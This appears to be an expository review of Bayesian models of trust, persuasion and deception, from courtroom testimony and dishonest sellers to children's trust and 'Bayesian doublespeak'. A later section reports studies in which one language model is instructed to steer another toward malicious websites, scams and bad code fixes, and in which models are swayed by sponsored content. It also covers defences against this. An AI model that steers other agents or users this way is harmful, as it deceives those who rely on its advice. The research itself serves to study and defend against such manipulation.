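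Zheng, Li and Beaver see three obstacles to using RSA for courtroom testimony: nobody can list the possible states in advance, the witness and the prosecutor have different utilities, and the witness must also consider a third party, the jury. They therefore scored each answer by how much it helped or hurt the witness's side, with adjustments for evasiveness and contradiction, instead of predicting what a witness will say. Three annotators scored about 800 turns. The scores predicted an annotator's own opinion of who was winning about 75% of the time, although the annotators often disagreed with one another about who was winning. Each annotator supplied both the scores and the opinion, so the figure is weak evidence of how a real jury would react.

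The language models that Zheng, Li and Beaver tested, from 2024 and 2025, were good at detecting evasive answers but poor at assessing whether an answer helped the witness. When a flight attendant deflected a question about a falsified report, for instance, GPT-4o rated her answer as harmful to her case, whereas the researchers judge that it helped her. Versions of the models that reasoned before answering often did worse.

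Historians face a similar problem with sources they can no longer question. The biblical historian Baruch Halpern reads royal inscriptions by what he calls the Tiglath-Pileser principle, after an Assyrian king. When a king claims to have conquered a territory, Halpern asks what is the least the king could have done to make that claim. The king may only have burned a field at the territory's edge, but he probably did something, because his audience knew enough to reject a pure invention.

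*The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (Conradie, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) turns this rule into a formal model, which is also proposed for analysing propaganda. The model links each true state to the claims the narrator could make in it. Given a claim, the reader keeps every state linked to it. For example, if the adviser with the numbers exaggerates by up to 0.2, her report of 0.7 means the truth lies between 0.5 and 0.7. The reader needs no probabilities or utility weights, but must know how this narrator distorts the truth.

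Over a long story he can learn this from the narrator's earlier claims, which gives her a reason to plant a false pattern. Conradie and colleagues compare her to a conjuror who lets the audience think they have spotted how he cheats so that they miss the real trick. A reader who has learned to subtract 0.1 from everything the adviser says will be wrong by 0.1 when she tells the truth, and by much more if she has saved one big lie for when it matters.

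## Listeners who do not know what the speaker wants

Halpern's reader of royal inscriptions at least knows that the king is boasting. Most listeners are less sure what they are dealing with. A persuader can mislead a Bayesian listener on average only if he is wrong or unsure about her goals, and being unsure is the normal situation. He then has to infer the facts and the speaker's aims from the same words, as Bob did when he wondered whether Ann was just being nice about his poem:

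L1(w, t | u) ∝ S(u | w, t) × P(w) × P(t)

Here t is the speaker's type, meaning her set of utility weights, and P(t) is how common the listener thinks each type is. He adds up the results for all types to get his belief about the state alone.

### Two kinds of seller

Suppose some sellers are honest RSA speakers and the rest say "all passed" whatever happened. An honest seller says "all" only when all three units passed, and then 75% of the time. The buyer knows how common each kind of seller is but not which kind he has met. If 5% are dishonest, hearing "all passed" leaves him with these beliefs:

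| | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller is honest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.781 |
| Seller always says "all" | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.055 | 0.055 |

His belief in w = 3 has risen from 25% to 84%, but his belief that the seller is dishonest has also risen, from 5% to 22%. He can't be more certain about either from one sentence, because an honest seller with three good units and a dishonest seller with none would say the same thing.

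| Share of sellers who always say "all" | Belief in w = 3 after "all" | Belief that this seller is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 1 |

If every seller is dishonest, the buyer ignores the words and nobody deceives him. A dishonest seller does best when she is rare, because honest sellers make "all passed" credible. Her presence harms them, since even a true "all passed" no longer makes the buyer certain. The buyer hasn't made a mistake in any of these rows. With 5% dishonest sellers, about 84 of every 100 claims of "all passed" are true, and he assigns each claim that same probability of being true.

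"Some passed" has the opposite effect. Only an honest seller would say it, so the buyer knows she is honest and gives w = 3 a probability of 1/9, as before.

The buyer can also judge whether the seller is honest by hearing about more lots, without testing any units. An honest seller says "all" about only 3 lots in 16, so each time a seller says it about a new lot, the odds that she is dishonest go up by a factor of 5.3. After three in a row, the buyer thinks it 89% likely that she always says "all", and only 33% likely that the third lot is all good.

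### A puppet who always lies

A speaker can also be wrong through ignorance. Scontras and colleagues point out that a listener can infer how much a speaker knows, for example by taking "all" as a sign that she has looked at everything. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) used the title phrase for people's defences against being misinformed, and distinguished checking a speaker's competence from checking her honesty. Vigilance is the opposite of blind trust but is compatible with ordinary trust. People walking down a crowded street, for example, trust one another not to collide but still watch where others are going.

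Some philosophers and psychologists think people instead believe what they hear by default. In experiments by Daniel Gilbert, participants read statements supposedly about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Those distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to be careful, because they could infer nothing from learning what a Monishna isn't. Other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and did not find automatic acceptance. In the listener's equation, a trusting person's P(t) assigns most of the probability to helpful speakers.

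*Epistemic trust* (Shafto, Eaves and colleagues, 2012) used this idea to model how young children decide whom to believe. An informant in the model is either knowledgeable, with the right belief about an object's name, or ignorant, with a random belief. She is also either helpful or unhelpful. She picks a label using the teacher's rule from Bayesian pedagogy, with an exponent of 1 if she is helpful and −1 if she isn't. Unlike the providers in the rectangle game, she may say something false.

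The child infers the correct label, the informant's knowledge and the informant's helpfulness together, and can't tell from a single wrong label whether the informant is ignorant or malicious. Suppose there are four possible labels and a knowledgeable liar never gives the right one. An ignorant informant who guesses would be wrong three times in four, so three wrong labels are only 2.4 times as likely to come from the liar as from the ignorant informant.

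Shafto and colleagues compared the model with four published experiments on four-year-olds. The children preferred to learn new words from whoever had named familiar objects more accurately. They preferred their own preschool teacher to a stranger, but switched if the teacher got familiar words wrong and the stranger got them right. They also sided with a majority, which makes sense because people who are guessing rarely agree. In the last experiment, a puppet looked under two cups and pointed to the one that supposedly hid a candy. After hearing that the puppet was a "big liar", the children chose the other cup about 77% of the time.

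The model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.82. A mild initial expectation of helpfulness, 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, was enough to fit those choices. Three-year-olds kept trusting the puppet after the warning, and an initial expectation of 0.9 fit their choices best. Younger children may therefore fail to spot a liar because they start out so sure that people are helpful.

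The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Shafto and colleagues acknowledge that three-year-olds may not know what "liar" means. They also set the strength of the younger children's expectations higher before fitting the 0.9, so the data did not determine that part of the difference. And the model covers only the step from "he lies" to "choose the other cup", because the modellers entered the warning as a prior belief that the puppet was unhelpful.

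### A friend with a referral bonus

Most advisers are neither devoted to the listener nor out to harm him. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, give the speaker a mixture of motives:

speaker's reward = benevolence × listener's reward + (1 − benevolence) × her own reward

The speaker's benevolence ranges from 0 to 1. She predicts what a naive listener would do after each thing she could say, then chooses what to say using a softmax over the reward she would get. The vigilant listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer how good her recommendation is for him, given what he believes about her benevolence and what she stands to gain.

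If the listener is sure that the speaker's benevolence is 0, her advice doesn't change his beliefs. He ignores what she stands to gain if he is sure her benevolence is 1. Between these extremes, a bigger reward for her weakens the advice, because she might have given it for the reward. Suppose half of all credit cards would suit you, and a friend with nothing to gain recommends only cards that would. You can then be sure that a card she recommends will suit you. But if a bonus would lead her to recommend any card, the chance that it suits you is still one half.

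Oktar and colleagues asked 77 people to imagine that a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner had recommended a credit card. Participants then learned that the recommender would get a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000 if the participant signed up. They drew stronger conclusions from people they considered more altruistic, and became more sceptical as the bonus grew. A stranger's recommendation could even count against the card, pushing their opinion of it below neutral. The simulations could not produce this result because they left out the possibility that the card was bad for the listener.

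A larger study, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), added advice about houses and medical prescriptions. The researchers entered 626 participants' own ratings of each adviser's benevolence and incentives into the model. Across the 16 combinations of adviser and incentive, its predictions correlated with people's average judgements at 0.94 to 0.99.

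A much simpler rule, which only subtracts the adviser's incentive from her benevolence, did just as well as the Bayesian model. It explained 31.9% of the variation in individual answers, compared with 31.7%, and had the better AIC score. The Bayesian model was better only at predicting how much less a bonus matters when it goes to somebody close.

The second experiment, with 555 people, separated the two explanations by giving the adviser and the listener a shared interest. For example, the credit card company now split the bonus equally between adviser and listener, and drug companies paid doctors according to how well their patients had done. A bigger incentive should then make the advice more believable, and people's judgements changed accordingly. The Bayesian model's predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with people's average judgements in all three scenarios, while the subtraction rule's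 correlations were negative, between −0.21 and −0.59.

A rule that added the incentive instead would have worked here, as the researchers point out, but neither rule works in both experiments. People evidently consider whether what is good for the adviser is also good for them. It is less clear whether they do so by simulating her choice of words, because someone who knew when to add the incentive and when to subtract it would give similar answers. The researchers also gave participants a lot of help by stating the incentives outright and explaining beforehand that the rewards were shared, and they excluded 83 people who hadn't understood this.

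### Learning from selective truths

A listener has a harder task when everything the speaker says is true and he must guess her bias. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an investigator, funded by a drug company, who truthfully reports that some patients improved but doesn't mention that most did not. In the paper's simulations, credulous listeners, who assumed that speakers wanted to inform them, learned quickly from cooperative speakers but were easy to persuade. Vigilant listeners, who allowed for bias, learned more slowly but inferred the truth more accurately, even from speakers who only wanted to persuade.

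A variation on the seller example shows why speed and safety conflict. Suppose the seller can say only "some passed" or "some failed", and makes several remarks about the same three units. If one or two units passed, both sentences are true and equally informative, so an honest seller uses each half the time. A persuader says "some passed" whenever at least one did. Now suppose the buyer hears "some passed" five times in a row.

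| What the buyer assumed about the seller | Belief that all three passed |
|---|---|
| Certainly honest | 0.94 |
| Equally likely to be honest or a persuader | 0.49 |

The credulous buyer reasons that an honest seller with a failed unit would probably have mentioned it by now. He learns the truth much faster than the vigilant buyer if the seller is honest, but is badly wrong if she is a persuader with one good unit. The vigilant buyer knows that a persuader would have said the same thing with one, two or three good units, so in this example the repetition can never take him above 0.5. In Fang and colleagues' account, listeners likewise resist because they reason about what else the speaker could have said.

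The rectangle game showed that real people are much worse at this than the simulated listeners. Alister and colleagues describe the right response to an unhelpful provider as fairly simple (draw a large rectangle), but many participants wrote that they didn't know what to make of the clues and had guessed. The gap between people and the model may be smaller than it looks, because the model treated all rectangles as equally likely before any clues were given, while people may have expected medium-sized ones.

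Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2024), in *Practicing deception does not make you better at handling it*, found that learners who had tried to mislead someone still struggled when others tried the same trick on them. In the teaching experiments, by contrast, learners did better after they had been teachers. In the full set of deception experiments (Alister et al., 2026), having chosen clues for others seemed to make one problem worse. People with this experience had particular trouble accepting that random clues were random, and continued to treat them as helpful.

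These results differ from those of the credit card studies, where people closely matched a Bayesian model, but the rectangle game also requires more inference. To judge a friend's recommendation, you only have to decide how much to discount it. In the rectangle game, you also have to work out which wrong answer the provider hoped you would reach, and use that to interpret the clues. The models do both with a single application of Bayes' rule. People seem fairly good at deciding whom to distrust when told about the incentives, but poor at working out what to believe instead.

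### Language models as listeners

Language models also process a lot of text that people wrote for reasons other than informing them. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the models take the writer's motives into account.

The first test was a game in which two players estimate the difference between the numbers of blue and yellow dots in a picture. The second player then sees a number from the first, either given as deliberate advice or "spied" by the second player. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved further towards spied answers than towards advice, as people do, and gave more weight to the other player's number when the two shared rewards. But prompting the models to reason first made them easier to influence. In three of the four conditions with reasoning, they moved more than 60% of the way to the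 other player's number, whereas people moved about 35%.

Wu and colleagues then gave ten models the recommendations about credit cards, houses and prescriptions. They asked each model how much it trusted each adviser and how attractive each incentive was, and calculated what a rational listener with those opinions would conclude. For six of the models, the table shows how well their judgements correlated with the rational listener's and with people's.

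| Model | With the rational listener | With people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, did worse than the larger non-reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was reasonably high (0.79) when the recommendation was addressed to the model itself, but fell to −0.14 when the model was advising a user who had received one.

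For a more realistic test, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three of the models how good each product was. The correlations with the rational listener fell sharply, to 0.19 at most, and several were about zero. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives helped somewhat. The largest improvement was GPT-4o's, from −0.01 to 0.31. The models' answers also matched the rational listener's better on short segments than on long ones, which suggests that other details interfered with their judgments.

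The correlation could be near zero even if the models didn't believe the adverts. The rational listener considers only trust and incentives, but Wu and colleagues note that the models may also have been responding to signs of competence. Every channel also had a sponsor, so the channels' incentives probably varied less than bonuses of $0 to $1,000 do, and that alone would lower the correlation.

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) measured newer models' actions instead of their statements about a product. Each model had to find a safe download among real malicious websites, pick the best deal among listings that included a real scam, or choose which of four code changes would fix a security flaw. A second model, GPT-5, had the right answer and sent suggestions. Its instructions were either to help the first model or to steer it away from the best choice, and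 the first model was not told which.

Without advice, the six models solved between 67% and 74% of the tasks on average. Helpful advice raised the overall success rate by 20 percentage points and malicious advice lowered it by 41. The damage varied widely by task. Malicious advice lowered Claude Opus 4.8's success rate by 75 points on the website tasks but only 10 on the code tasks, though the website figure is rough because there were only four such tasks. Models that were better at a task on their own were not reliably better at resisting malicious advice.

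In a modified version of the experiment, Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate each suggested action from −1 to 1 before seeing where it led. Every model's average rating was negative for malicious suggestions and positive for helpful ones. So the models could generally tell good suggestions from bad ones but had difficulty acting on that judgement. The people in the rectangle game, by contrast, knew that the provider was against them but couldn't evaluate the clues.

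Robinson and colleagues handle vigilance outside the model. Their program treats the model's ratings as evidence about the adviser's aims and uses Bayes' rule to update an estimate of those aims. It then weighs this against an estimate of how well the model would do alone to determine whether to follow the advice. This brought performance under malicious advice back to about the unadvised level and kept most of the benefit of helpful advice. The program resembles the buyer who judges a seller by her claims, except that it relies on the model's ability to recognise bad suggestions, so an adviser whose bad suggestions looked good would go undetected by both the model and the program.

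### A deceiver who sounds like an honest source

A seller who always says "all passed" gives herself away by how often she says it. A cleverer seller could choose her words at random, but say "none", "some" and "all" exactly as often as an honest seller does (in 1/4, 9/16 and 3/16 of lots). The buyer's opinion of her honesty would then never change, however many lots she described. She can't say "all passed" as often as the first seller, but the buyer believes it more when she does. If half of all sellers are like her, he gives w = 3 a probability of 0.63 when he hears "all passed", compared with 0.37 if that half always say it.

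Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) proved in *Bayesian Doublespeak* that this kind of imitation can stop rational listeners from ever learning the truth. In their model, a sender repeatedly receives private evidence about a yes-or-no question and sends a message each time. The evidence points to the right answer, for example, 75% of the time. Listeners know this figure but not whether the sender wants them to find the truth. They hear an unlimited number of messages before they act.

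Suppose 75% of the messages say "yes". An honest sender would produce this pattern if the answer is yes, but if the answer is no, so would a malevolent sender who reverses every piece of evidence. Cheng and Hsiaw call this *mirroring*. In *mimicking*, a sender who wants everybody to believe "yes" ignores the evidence and says "yes" at random 75% of the time. In both cases, listeners soon know the exact frequency of each message, but more messages don't help them work out whether the sender is honest or what the answer is.

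So listeners who reason flawlessly from the same endless messages can still disagree. Suppose two people each think there is a 70% chance that the sender is honest and a 30% chance that it is a mirroring sender. One starts by giving "yes" a probability of 0.50 and ends at 0.70. The other starts at 0.20 and ends at 0.37. Both have moved towards "yes", but they will act on opposite conclusions. If they had been sure that the sender was honest, both would have become certain of "yes".

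Cheng and Hsiaw proved that listeners are sure to learn the truth only if no type of sender sends pure noise and no type's messages match those that another type would send if the answer were different. In equilibrium, imitation is possible whenever listeners are unsure whether the sender is honest. They would ignore a sender they knew to be dishonest, so the imitator depends on honest senders, as the dishonest seller did.

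Fact-checking doesn't solve the problem because only some listeners find it worthwhile. The sender can still mislead the rest, so she has no reason to change her strategy. A sender who cares about her reputation may give up doublespeak, but that can leave only a babbling equilibrium, in which her messages convey no information. Cheng and Hsiaw also show that a policymaker who is suspicious of the sender may do better to allow her one message than an unlimited number, because a long, consistent record makes a dishonest sender more convincing.

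The imitating seller is easier to catch than Cheng and Hsiaw's sender, because the buyer can check her claim about each lot by using the units. When she says "all passed", she is wrong three times in four, so a buyer who keeps track will catch her quickly. Cheng and Hsiaw's listeners act only once, on a single question, and may not learn the answer until it is too late.
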